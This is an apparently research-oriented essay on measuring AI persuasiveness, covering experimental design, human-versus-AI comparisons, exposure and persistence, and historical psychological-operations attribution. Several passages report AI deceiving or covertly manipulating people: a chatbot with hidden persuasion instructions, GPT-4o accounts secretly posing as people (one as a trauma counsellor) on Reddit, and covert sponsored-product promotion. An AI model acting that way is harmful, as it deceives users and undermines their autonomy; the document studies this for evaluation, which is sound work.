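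Dropout can undo random assignment if more people leave one group than another. Between 3.5% and 5% of participants left after meeting their persuader, and in two of the four experiments fewer people left the AI and control groups than the groups with human persuaders. The people who left human persuaders may have been those who would have been persuaded least, or most. The researchers tested the worst case by trimming the group with less dropout until both groups had lost the same share.

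Suppose 3% of people drop out of the AI group and 6% drop out of the human group. The researcher removes the most persuaded 3% or so of those who stayed in the AI group. Even if the people removed had moved 50 points more than average, the AI's effect would fall by only about 1.6 points. In the actual study, the AI remained ahead after this adjustment.

### What makes one model more persuasive than another

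The 2025 *Science* study is the best source on this because it varied the models and their instructions on a large scale. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* summarises its three experiments, in which nearly 77,000 people took part and 19 models argued for 707 political positions. Researchers instructed the models to use one of eight strategies, such as storytelling, moral reframing or giving information.

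Larger models were modestly more persuasive than smaller ones given the same later training, in which developers adjust how a model behaves. The later training mattered more than size. After the researchers trained a small open model on examples of persuasive conversations, it matched or beat much larger frontier models. Two versions of one frontier model, released seven months apart, differed in persuasiveness by more than the researchers would predict from using a hundred times as much computing in initial training. A developer therefore can't assume that a small model is unpersuasive, or that an old result still holds after an update.

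Personalisation added less than one percentage point to persuasiveness. Telling models to emphasise facts and evidence did more. It raised persuasiveness by 27% over a basic instruction to be persuasive. Chen and colleagues give the same gain as 2.26 points, which implies that the basic instruction moved people by about 8.4 points and the instruction to emphasise facts and evidence by about 10.6.

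Whatever made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. AISI warns against concluding that false claims persuade better than true ones, since a model pushed to supply more facts may run out of reliable ones. In the expert persuader study, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, which supports this caution. Its participants were also bad at noticing errors. The correlation between the share of false claims in a conversation and participants' feeling that their partner had lied was only 0.05. Evaluators should check accuracy separately, because participants' trust in a model is a poor guide to how accurate it is.

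Chen and colleagues tried the same informative instruction on newer models and found no overall benefit. They ran two experiments with 19,145 people on raising the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the second experiment, the chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view. The figures show how many more people per hundred took the chatbot's side than in the control group.

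| Model | Plain instruction | Informative instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 ranks first with the plain instruction and last with the informative one. Averaged over both, Claude leads with 18.7, followed by GPT-5 with 15.6, Gemini 3 with 14.7 and Grok 4 with 11.8. The standard errors range from about 2 to 5 points, so some of this order is uncertain. Still, an evaluator who used only the informative instruction would have seriously underestimated GPT-5. To find out what a model can do, an evaluator should try several instructions and report the best result as well as the average.

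To explain the differences, Chen and colleagues had a model rate the tactics in 4,790 conversations. Calls to action, such as urging someone to phone their representative, were most strongly associated with changed attitudes. But a chatbot may suggest action because the person already seems convinced. The *Science* study assigned strategies at random, which rules out that explanation for its results.

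### Models against human persuaders

In 2025 the evidence suggested that models and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the models, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. The individual results varied more than chance would explain, so models may have been more persuasive than people in some settings and less persuasive in others. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation.

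Chen and colleagues compared newer models with political advertising. On immigration, talking to a chatbot raised support by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. Their minimum wage video failed to load, so they used an estimate from an earlier study. The original estimate was 9.7 points, which fell to 5.9 when they reweighted it to match the new participants. The chatbots raised support by 13.6 points, so the reweighting nearly doubled their lead, from 3.9 points to 7.7.

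These results can help a campaign choose between a chatbot and an advert. They are weaker evidence that AI argues better than people, because the chatbots also had more time and could respond. The Social Science Research Council's 1949 essay made the related objection that a fair comparison of two media needs a sizeable sample of products from each, as well as a sample of viewers. A single video may be an unusually good or bad example of human persuasion.

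*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* deals with both objections by having hundreds of people argue in the same chat format as the models. The best human persuaders in most groups could win £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues themselves.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect, in points out of 100 | AI's lead, in points |
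|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

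The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it tied with the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the study's conditions, the average number of claims closely tracked the average persuasive effect.

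This is good evidence that the volume of information explains much of the AI's lead. But the limit changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The slowed AI also still wrote about a quarter more in total than the coached debaters, averaging 6.4 exchanges of 55 words to their 4.7 exchanges of 59 words, yet it was only as persuasive as they were.

The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI's lead was 14.7 pence, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1.

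The paper also describes the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is much less certain because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the AI's lead stays at 14.7 pence, the AI could be about two to eleven times as effective. The canvassers were also typing to strangers, and may do better face to face.

### How many people an experiment needs

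A researcher comparing two equal groups needs about 16/d² people in each, where d is the expected effect in standard deviations. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

The formula follows from the standard error of the difference between two group averages, which is √(2/n) standard deviations with n people in each group. A result counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To get a significant result 80% of the time, the true effect d must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.8 in total. So d = 2.8 × √(2/n), which rearranges to n = 15.7/d², usually rounded to 16/d².

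The table assumes a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25.

| Effect in standard deviations | Effect in points | People per group | A comparison with an effect of about this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 9 | 125 | A persuasive conversation against a neutral one |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 1,600 | An informative instruction against a basic one |
| 0.034 | 0.85 | 14,000 | A personalised conversation against a generic one |

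A developer needs about 250 participants to show that a model persuades people, but thousands to show that one version is more persuasive than another. The difference between versions is smaller, and detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many participants. An experiment with 100 people per group that finds no benefit from personalisation therefore provides almost no evidence about whether personalisation helps.

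Asking for people's views beforehand greatly reduces the number of participants an experiment needs. If answers before and after correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first answer removes 64% of the variance, and the required sample falls from 1,600 people per group to about 580. If researchers expect 5% of participants to drop out, they have to recruit about 5% more. Comparing seven models with each other involves 21 pairs, and on average about one pair will look significantly different by chance even if all seven models are equally persuasive. A stricter significance level makes this less likely but requires more people.

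The expert persuader study recruited as many people as time and money allowed, without making such a calculation in advance. It aimed for about 1,000 conversations with each class of human persuader. By the formula, 1,000 in each group is enough to detect a difference of about 3 points, before accounting for precision gained from the earlier ratings or lost to repeat participants. That was enough to detect the gaps between AI and humans, which were all above 4 points, but not to settle whether coaching works. The interval for the debaters' improvement ran from −0.5 to 2.5 points, which includes both no effect and a gain of more than a quarter on their original score.

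### Paid attention and guessing the aim

Participants in the expert persuader study earned about £12 an hour, and their conversations about policy lasted a median of 14 minutes. AISI acknowledges that it is unclear how many people would have such conversations voluntarily.

Participants received the same pay whether they talked to the AI or a human, so pay alone can't explain why the AI was more persuasive. But pay may still have increased the AI's lead, which depended on long, dense messages that paid participants have more reason to finish. People who skim might miss much of what made the AI more persuasive, but they would miss less in a debater's 54-word message. An evaluator could test this by making it easy to leave the conversation and recording how much of each message people read.

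Participants may also guess what the researchers want and answer accordingly. The design makes this easy, because they state a view, hear arguments against it and then answer the same questions again. Some soldiers in the film studies guessed the purpose despite the camouflage and anonymity. When asked what *The Battle of Britain* was for, 27% of those who answered wrote something like "to raise our morale". The film still did not make soldiers keener to fight, so people don't always go along with an aim they recognise.

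Several results suggest that politeness doesn't fully explain the AI findings. Human persuaders argued as openly as the AI did, so a general wish to please should have raised both scores. Donating cost participants real money, which makes politeness a less likely motive. Some of the change in attitudes also lasted for months, which is hard to explain if people were just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. But only a small part of the effect lasted that long, so politeness may have contributed to the rest. Evaluators could use the Army's method of putting the final questions in a separate survey on many subjects, if an ethics board agrees and they explain the purpose afterwards.

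### How long the effects last

The researchers contacted their participants again in September 2026. In the three experiments on attitudes, 2,782 people answered five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had fallen to 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

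The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up. In the attitude experiments, however, they found no difference in return rates between the AI and human groups, and the AI's lead remained after they adjusted for which participants did not return.

Two measurements can't show how the effect faded in between. If it shrank at a steady rate over ten months, it halved about every three and a half months, and a conversation in September would still matter in a November election. It would hardly matter if most of the effect disappeared within a week. Somebody assessing an election risk needs to measure the effect again after roughly the time between the likely campaign and the vote. The study also didn't test whether repeated conversations might sustain the effect.

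In the film studies, soldiers tested nine weeks after watching *The Battle of Britain* remembered only about half as many facts as soldiers tested after one week. Yet on more than half of 15 opinion questions, the film's effect was larger after nine weeks. Hovland and colleagues called this a "sleeper effect". It became a textbook finding, but later psychologists failed to reproduce it in seven experiments, and others obtained it only under particular conditions. The nine-week figures also came from different companies than the one-week figures, with only two in the film group and two in the control group, so differences between companies could account for some of the apparent growth. To measure persistence, an evaluator should retest the same people, as the AI researchers did.

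### Topics on which people have weak opinions

People are easier to persuade on a policy they have never thought about than on one they have argued over for years. In the expert persuader study, the debaters picked the ten positions they expected to argue most persuasively. This was fair to the human side, but it probably also favoured topics on which people are easy to persuade, so effects of that size may not carry over to issues such as abortion or party loyalty.

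The AI also persuaded people who started out opposed. After talking to it, 48% of them supported the position, compared with 24–34% for the different classes of human persuader. The AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Chen and colleagues also found sizeable effects on two well-known issues, immigration and the minimum wage.

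Someone can oppose a policy without holding that view firmly or caring much about it. Evaluators can ask participants beforehand how important the issue is to them and how certain they are, and include a few issues on which most people are certain. If a model moves people by ten points on tuition fees and by one point on abortion, its average over a long list of policies would be a poor guide to how well it could persuade voters in an election fought over abortion.

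## Allowing for who hears the message outside the laboratory

People in a persuasion experiment read the message because a researcher pays them to. Outside the laboratory, a strong message may never arrive, and people who receive it may not notice it, trust it or remember it when the time comes to act. A failure at any of these steps can eliminate its effect. Armies plan how to get messages delivered and noticed, but their assessments have often counted only the messages sent. AI researchers now disagree about how much of the effect measured in a laboratory persists outside it.

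### From delivery to effect

In an invented example, a model moves people by 10 points on a 100-point scale in the laboratory, and a campaign then uses it to text voters. The campaign has working phone numbers for half the population, and a tenth of those people reply and have a conversation, so the model reaches 5% of the population. Half the effect lasts until polling day. The average change across the population is then 10 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.25 points.

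This assumes that the people who reply respond as the laboratory participants did. The 0.25 figure is too high if most of them already support the candidate, because their support cannot rise much, and it may be too low if they reply because they are undecided.

A reply rate of one in ten is probably generous. Tadepalli cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters responded, and 10–20% of those who did stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters targeted, that is 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports that even fewer people, 73 out of 8,000, were willing to talk about politics with an AI. That figure is second-hand, and willingness must depend on how people are asked, but both rates are far below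 the near-total participation in an experiment.

Trust matters even after a conversation has begun. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT over three rounds. Some first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their party. This warning reduced persuasion by 28%, and those who read it pushed back more during the conversation. A real campaign's opponents would have good reason to spread such warnings. In the invented example, a reduction of that size would lower the laboratory effect to 7.2 points and the population average to 0.18.

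How much of a message's effect remains depends on how long people have to wait before acting. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the paper on the large UK study also published in *Science*, reports that 36–42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. In the study of expert persuaders, about 15% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. The assumption that half the effect lasts therefore suits a vote within a few weeks better than one next year.

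### Reach and frequency

Military planners describe contact with an audience by reach (the share of the audience a channel gets to) and frequency (how often the channel gets to them). The accessibility ratings in target audience analysis combine the two. Under the US Army's 2003 manual, soldiers schedule when, where and how often each message in a series will appear.

An evaluator should report how many people a message reaches separately from how often each person hears it. A radio announcement that reaches a fifth of the audience five times produces as many contacts as one that reaches everybody once. Reaching everybody once is clearly better for a warning about a minefield, but reaching fewer people more often might be better for changing a habit that people are slow to give up, provided that repetition helps.

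There is little evidence on whether the effects of repeated exposure add up. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found in *Dynamic Persuasion* that a short article or video clip can have an effect for up to a week. But they also concluded that an experiment to detect how the effects of repeated doses of partisan media add up would need an unrealistic number of people.

Repetition can also backfire. In a study described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, researchers repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. With repetition, people well disposed towards scientific authority found the messages easier to read and became more likely to support action, while people hostile to it found them exhausting and became less likely to. A planner who counted only contacts would have recorded both groups as successes.

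Reach also affects the choice between a conversation and an ordinary post. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports that conversations in the *Science* study were 41–52% more persuasive than single static messages. A post would therefore have about the same total effect as a conversation if it reached one and a half times as many people and they read it as carefully as the participants did. A post can easily reach a hundred times as many people as agree to chat with a bot, so it may have the larger total effect outside the laboratory.

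### Counting output as if it were effect

Reach is hard to measure, but every unit knows how many leaflets it printed. In *Twelve (Mis)Steps from Sober Assessments*, Major Kara Masick, who has assessed information operations for the US military, explains why staff are tempted to present such counts as success. They want to prove the worth of influence work alongside weapons whose results are immediate, and they often assess their own operations. Masick admits to having put "looking better over getting better". Output counts make a unit look better because they rise whenever it works harder, whether or not anyone pays attention to its messages.

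*Unheard Voice*, a 2022 report on covert pro-Western accounts by the research company Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, looked instead at the audience's response. It studied accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed for breaking their rules, many of which posed as independent people or news outlets for readers in Central Asia and the Middle East. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets. Only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers, and the two most-followed accounts in the Twitter data openly declared a connection to the US military. *Unheard Voice* concluded that the data showed the limits of using fake accounts to build influence.

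Masick objects that likes and followers leave out people who read without responding. An earlier study evaluated a US State Department team that argued with critics of America on Arabic websites, and it had the same problem. The team's target readers "leave no evidence of their reactions online", so the evaluators could not tell whether the arguments convinced any of them. People also tend to keep quiet when they think they hold a minority view, and someone who privately agrees with a pro-American post may have good reasons not to like it in public.

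The objection is valid but limited. If one reader in a hundred likes a post, 0.49 likes implies about 49 readers, and if one in a thousand does, it implies about 490. Likes alone can't show which is right, although the platform's view counts could. Masick also points out that the accounts were not a random sample of the operation, and that comparing covert accounts with overt ones is a crude way to judge whether concealment reduces influence. The overt accounts might have been older or better promoted.

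But silent readers are only a possibility, and a commander can't count them as persuaded. The engagement figures do support the conclusion that most of the posts reached few people, because platforms tend to show popular posts to more people. They don't show how the posts affected the thinking of those who read them.

Campaign chatbots can hold thousands of conversations in a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes AI platforms that train bots to sound like political candidates, and reports that people in the texting industry disagree about their value. Some expect the bots to transform campaigning, while others call political texts a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve. The number of conversations can't settle this disagreement because it is a measure of performance, like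 the number of leaflets.

### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

The best evidence on exposure comes from an experiment that let people use a chatbot for whatever they liked. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. The first group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without saying that it was trying to persuade them. The second group used the same chatbot without those instructions. The third group did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

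Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. Kalla equates these effects to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, they would be about 0.9 and 9 points. The open conversation was therefore about as persuasive as those in earlier experiments, so unusual stubbornness among these participants is unlikely to explain the small stealth effect.

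A sample of this size leaves some uncertainty about the smaller effect. If the three groups were equal, each had about 1,050 people, and the 95% margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier answers might reduce it to about 0.05. With either margin, the stealth effect could be zero or two to three times the estimate, but it could not plausibly be close to 0.36.

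It is harder to say why the effect was so small, because the average depends on both how often the topic came up and how well the chatbot argued when it did. The stealth effect is about 9% of the open one. The average would be about 0.034 if 9% of participants had a relevant conversation and each moved as far as people in the open conversation did. In that case, the same chatbot might be much more influential on a subject that people ask about every day. The average would be the same if everybody had relevant conversations but moved only about 9% as far, which would mean that arguments slipped into other conversations are weak. Timing may also have contributed, since the open conversation came last and its effect had less time to fade.

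An evaluator who repeats this design should count how often the topic arises for each participant and report the count next to the average effect. People who ask about economic policy differ from people who don't, so it is fairer to compare participants who raised the topic with those in the ordinary-chatbot group who also raised it than with that whole group. This comparison works only up to the point where the hidden instructions could have changed the course of the conversation.

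The experiment covers one policy and a chatbot that didn't raise the subject itself. One that did would reach more people, but they might notice and stop using it. The experiment also provides little evidence about users who treat a chatbot as a friend or ask it directly how to vote. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right for people who use chatbots mainly for other things, but is less clear for those who would choose to have such a conversation.

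### Why is there so little visible AI persuasion?

Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion were as powerful in use as in experiments, people would have seen it working by now. Campaigns in the 2026 midterms spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models, in which none of the five operations scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale. Some of the operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts.

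The election result is weak evidence. The failure of an AI-generated advertisement tells us little about conversation, where models do best. Polls can be wrong by four points for many reasons, and an error of that size would hide a shift of a quarter of a point, as in the invented example. The result makes an enormous effect unlikely but is consistent with a small effect or none.

The influence operations are better evidence, but only of poor reach. The Breakout Scale measures how far material spreads between communities and platforms, not whether it changes the minds of people who see it. The low scores therefore support Simon's version of the argument, that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them.

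*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and places current AI's overall persuasive ability between that of a median person and a median professional. But Linch suspects that experiments miss some of what models can do. OpenAI contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones, but when researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, its accounts reached the 98th percentile of users at changing people's minds.

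The two percentiles are not directly comparable, since one comes from ratings and the other from users who reported that their view had changed. The Reddit accounts also lied about who they were (one posed as a trauma counsellor), which an ethical laboratory study would not allow. Users of that forum ask others to challenge their views, so the accounts had no trouble getting attention. Laboratory results may therefore overstate how many people a model would reach and understate what an unscrupulous user could do to those it did reach.

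The main counterargument is that scarce attention is a problem for people who send unwanted messages, and many people now go to chatbots by choice. Badouard (2026), in *« IA, dis-moi pour qui voter »*, writes that millions of people in France consult a chatbot every day, and expects the subject to play an important part in the coming election campaign. Huxiu argues that if one AI system becomes the usual way to search, shop and get political information, its owner could gain a lot of power even if each conversation has only a small effect. Companion chatbots and personal agents seem to strengthen the argument, because their users talk to them often and may trust them with decisions. However, nobody has yet run an experiment like Kalla's on companion users, so their greater trust is still a hypothesis worth testing.

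When people do talk to a persuasive model, some act on what it says. In the study of real petitions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with AI raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. *Import AI 462*, an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, quotes their expert persuader study on growing access to such systems (Clark, 2026). Hackenburg and colleagues think the remaining question is "how, where, and on whose behalf" people will use this ability.

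The phrase "on whose behalf" matters because a chatbot that people consult for advice doesn't necessarily push them in one direction. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Cheung (2026) had people make a donation decision after talking to an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. Participants judged the AI more trustworthy and more convincing than the human, and it gave them more facts, but donations did not differ between the groups. In the expert persuader study, a model whose task was to raise money did increase donations. This may be because an adviser encourages some people to give and others not to, which leaves the average unchanged. If so, the danger from widely used chatbots depends heavily on whether somebody has given them a side to argue for.

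Advertisers have a reason to want chatbots to promote their products. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes a useful test in which 2,012 people chose an electronic book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot. Unknown to them, some of the books were sponsored, and the chatbot promoted these. The design comes much closer to ordinary use than a debate on an assigned topic, because participants went to the chatbot for help with a task of their own. The outcome is also a real choice. An evaluator could adapt the test to other choices that people already ask chatbots about, such as which news article to read.

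### What falling costs change

Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods.

That saving is worthwhile for a campaign, but modest given that AI makes the conversation itself almost free. Presumably most of the remaining cost is getting people to take part, which cheaper models will not reduce. A campaign that must buy attention therefore gains much less from AI than you would expect from the price of a conversation. The company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to buy attention, because its users have already come to it. An evaluator should estimate the cost separately for an outsider who has to find an audience and for somebody who controls the chatbot's instructions.

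### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Another election result won't settle this disagreement. Neither will more laboratory experiments with volunteers, since both sides accept that models persuade people who sit down and talk to them.

Tadepalli and Simon would have a much stronger case if Kalla's result held for several topics, for companion chatbots and for chatbots that raise the subject themselves. Randomised trials by campaigns would also help their case if reply rates stayed at one or two per cent as the bots improved. On the other hand, if researchers randomly varied how a popular chatbot answered people who asked for voting advice, and those people's choices still differed weeks later, that would show that the effect survives outside the laboratory, at least for people who ask. It would then be a serious risk if records showed that a large share of voters do ask, or if the cost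 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, fell to a few dollars.

Campaign trials need careful design because low reply rates make large effects hard to detect. If 1.7% of voters reply and the model moves them by 10 points, the average among everyone texted changes by 0.17 points. A simple comparison of texted and untexted voters would need about 346,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change, assuming a standard deviation of 25 points.

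A better method is to text everybody and randomise only those who reply, half to a persuasive conversation and half to a neutral one. About 100 people in each group would be enough to detect a 10-point effect. At a 1.7% reply rate, the researcher would have to text about 12,000 people, and more to allow for those who don't answer the final survey. This design also gives a separate figure for exposure, because the reply rate is the share of texted people who were randomised.

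### Reporting exposure separately

A developer who has only a laboratory result should report it as the effect on people who take part in a conversation. Any claim about a population also needs an estimate of how many people would take part when the model is used in a particular way. The table shows how an evaluator might set this out for the invented text campaign.

| | Low | Central | High | Source of the estimate |
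|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory effect, in points | 8 | 10 | 12 | Randomised experiment |
| Share of population reached | 1% | 5% | 20% | Reply rates in similar campaigns |
| Share of effect that lasts | 40% | 50% | 60% | Follow-up survey |
| Average change in the population, in points | 0.03 | 0.25 | 1.4 | The three figures multiplied |

The low and high results assume that all three estimates are wrong in the same direction, so they are outer limits, not a confidence interval. Nearly all of the spread comes from exposure. Varying only the share reached gives results from 0.05 to 1 point, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 points when only the laboratory effect varies. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that research has concentrated too much on how persuasive digital messages are per person and too little on how many people they reach. In this example,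 a small field trial of reply rates would greatly improve the final estimate, while a bigger laboratory experiment would hardly improve it.

The same problem arises when a researcher starts from an effect in a whole population and wants to know how persuasive the message was. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of politicians' rhetoric and donations, uses a standard formula for the persuasion rate, the share of people who act because of a message among those who received it and would not otherwise have acted:

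f = (yₜ − y꜀) / (r × (eₜ − e꜀)) × 1 / (1 − y₀)

Here yₜ − y꜀ is the difference in the share of people donating between the treated and untreated groups, eₜ − e꜀ is the difference in exposure, and r is the assumed reach. The last term adjusts for y₀, the share who would have donated anyway. The same donations imply a persuasion rate of 0.94% if r is 1 and about 9.45% if r is 0.1. The study plots the rate for every reach between these values, so readers who disagree with one assumed reach can look up the rate for another. An AI evaluator can plot a population estimate across a range of assumed reaches in the same way.

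The exposure estimate should also include a date. If a company builds the model into a messaging app next year, the model may be no more persuasive, but the 5% estimate of its reach could be far too low.

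## Telling whether the message caused the change

People sometimes do what a message asks when they would have done it anyway. Attribution here means showing that the message caused the change, not identifying who sent it. The message's effect is the difference between what people did and what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so laboratory experiments estimate it using a randomly chosen comparison group that doesn't receive the message. Armies have mostly relied on the accounts of prisoners and defectors, who can explain why they gave up but can't know whether they would have done so without a leaflet.

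### The German army in the Second World War

The German army held together almost to the last weeks of the war, although the Allies tried hard to break its morale. Shils and Janowitz (1948), in *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II*, attributed this to the small group of men each soldier served with, which gave him comradeship and esteem. They held that Nazi convictions sustained the army "only to a very slight extent" (quoted in Library of Social Science, *Great Authors on World War II*, 2016). If so, leaflets that attacked Hitler's cause targeted convictions that did little to keep soldiers fighting.

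Stephen Hosmer's *Psychological Effects of U.S. Air Operations in Four Wars 1941-1991* (1996), a RAND study for the US Air Force, summarises reports from German prisoners. They said units were most likely to disintegrate when they were in a hopeless position, under devastating bombardment, or without food and medical care.

Peter Weidenreich had already reached a different answer during the war, also using interrogations of German prisoners. He listed fear, good leadership and faith in Hitler alongside comradeship. Prisoners are a poor sample for deciding between the two accounts, because the sample leaves out men who fought to the death, and men in Allied hands had a reason to play down their Nazism.

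The interviews also don't establish how much the propaganda achieved. A surrender leaflet might have no effect while a unit holds together but a large one once the unit is surrounded and hungry. The same men experienced the leaflets, shelling and encirclement, so their testimony isn't enough to separate the effects.

### Defectors in Vietnam

The Chieu Hoi ("Open Arms") programme promised forgiveness and good treatment to people who left the communist side for the South Vietnamese government. By Hosmer's count, about 122,000 military members of the Viet Cong, the communist force in the South, and some 79,000 civilians defected. Supporters of the programme credited it with these defections. A 1969 text on the page *THE NGUYEN TRAI PSYOP CAMPAIGN* of Psywarrior, a website about psychological operations, attributes a "dramatic increase" in defections to a heightened campaign. Supporters also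 took the Viet Cong's harsh measures against defectors as a sign of success, although the measures show only that Viet Cong leaders were worried.

Heavy communist losses in 1968 could also explain the 1969 increase. Hosmer cites Pentagon estimates that more than 60% of the communist forces in the field died in 1968, the year of their Tet offensive. People might well have wanted to leave after that, regardless of what the leaflets promised.

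When interviewers asked Viet Cong defectors about leaflets, they named the safe-conduct pass, which guaranteed humane treatment, as the one most likely to lead people to defect, but they mostly gave other reasons for their own decision to leave. *Viet Cong Motivation and Morale* (Carrier and Thomson, 1966), which drew on interviews and on the personnel cards of over a thousand defectors, found that the most common reasons were physical hardship, the family's need for money, fear of punishment by their own side, fear of death and homesickness. *Inducements and Deterrents to Defection* (Goure, 1968), a study of 125 defectors, adds Viet Cong taxes, forced recruitment and the arrest or execution of relatives.

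These answers are compatible with an effect from the leaflets. Hardship gives people a reason to leave, and a safe-conduct pass gives them a way to do it. People will probably mention the hardship when asked why they left, and the pass when asked about leaflets. Neither answer can show how many would have stayed without the pass.

The government also gave defectors vocational training, cash for any weapons they brought and, in some cases, housing and land. Even a perfect estimate of the programme's results would therefore combine the effect of the leaflets with the effect of these incentives.

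Who defected also helps show whether the leaflets caused the defections. North Vietnamese soldiers made up most of the communist main force from early 1968, and the leaflets came to focus mainly on them, but only about 1,200 had defected by mid-1971, less than 1% of all military defectors. Of about 183,000 defectors up to May 1971, only 1,226 held middle or high rank. Most military defectors were village guerrillas and militia, and Hosmer writes that many of them had got caught up in the war without embracing the cause.

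Some of these defectors would probably have left anyway. Hosmer notes that large numbers of Viet Cong are thought to have gone home to their villages. If the programme persuaded such a person to report to a government centre instead, the count of defectors rose by one but the Viet Cong lost no one extra. The count therefore doesn't measure how many fighters the programme took from the Viet Cong, though the government may still have gained, since some defectors joined its forces or helped find weapons.

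### The Iraqi surrenders of 1991

In the Gulf War, the US-led Coalition bombed Iraqi forces for 38 days and then defeated them in a 100-hour ground campaign. It also dropped about 29 million leaflets. Hosmer estimates that 160,000 of at most 400,000 Iraqi troops in the area deserted before the ground attack, and another 85,000 surrendered during it.

*PSYOP in Desert Shield Storm and Urban Freedom* makes the boldest claim, that messages "persuaded" about 44% of the Iraqi army to desert and more than 87,000 men to surrender. Hosmer estimates that 40% of the troops deserted for all reasons combined, so the article's figure leaves no desertions to attribute to bombing, hunger or war-weariness.

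The prisoners Hosmer studied indicated that all of these mattered. Many had already fought Iran for eight years and saw no point in dying for Kuwait. Front-line units were short of food and water. Iraqi commanders were worried about desertion as early as September 1990, four months before the Coalition began its leaflet drops and its own broadcasts.

Where the deserters went is also evidence against the boldest claim. The only destination named in Coalition messages was Saudi Arabia. Several thousand soldiers crossed into it before the ground war, but as many as 160,000 went home. However, crossing the lines meant passing mines and patrols, and the Iraqi government arrested the relatives of men who did it. A soldier persuaded by a leaflet to desert could therefore have gone home because it was safer.

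Hosmer also compares three wars and finds that, in a typical seven weeks, Iraqi troops received far fewer leaflets (29 million) than communist troops in Korea (close to 90 million) or Vietnam (some 670 million), yet gave up in much larger numbers. Across five periods in these wars, resistance collapsed only where troops came under sustained attack, ran short of food and then faced a prompt ground offensive.

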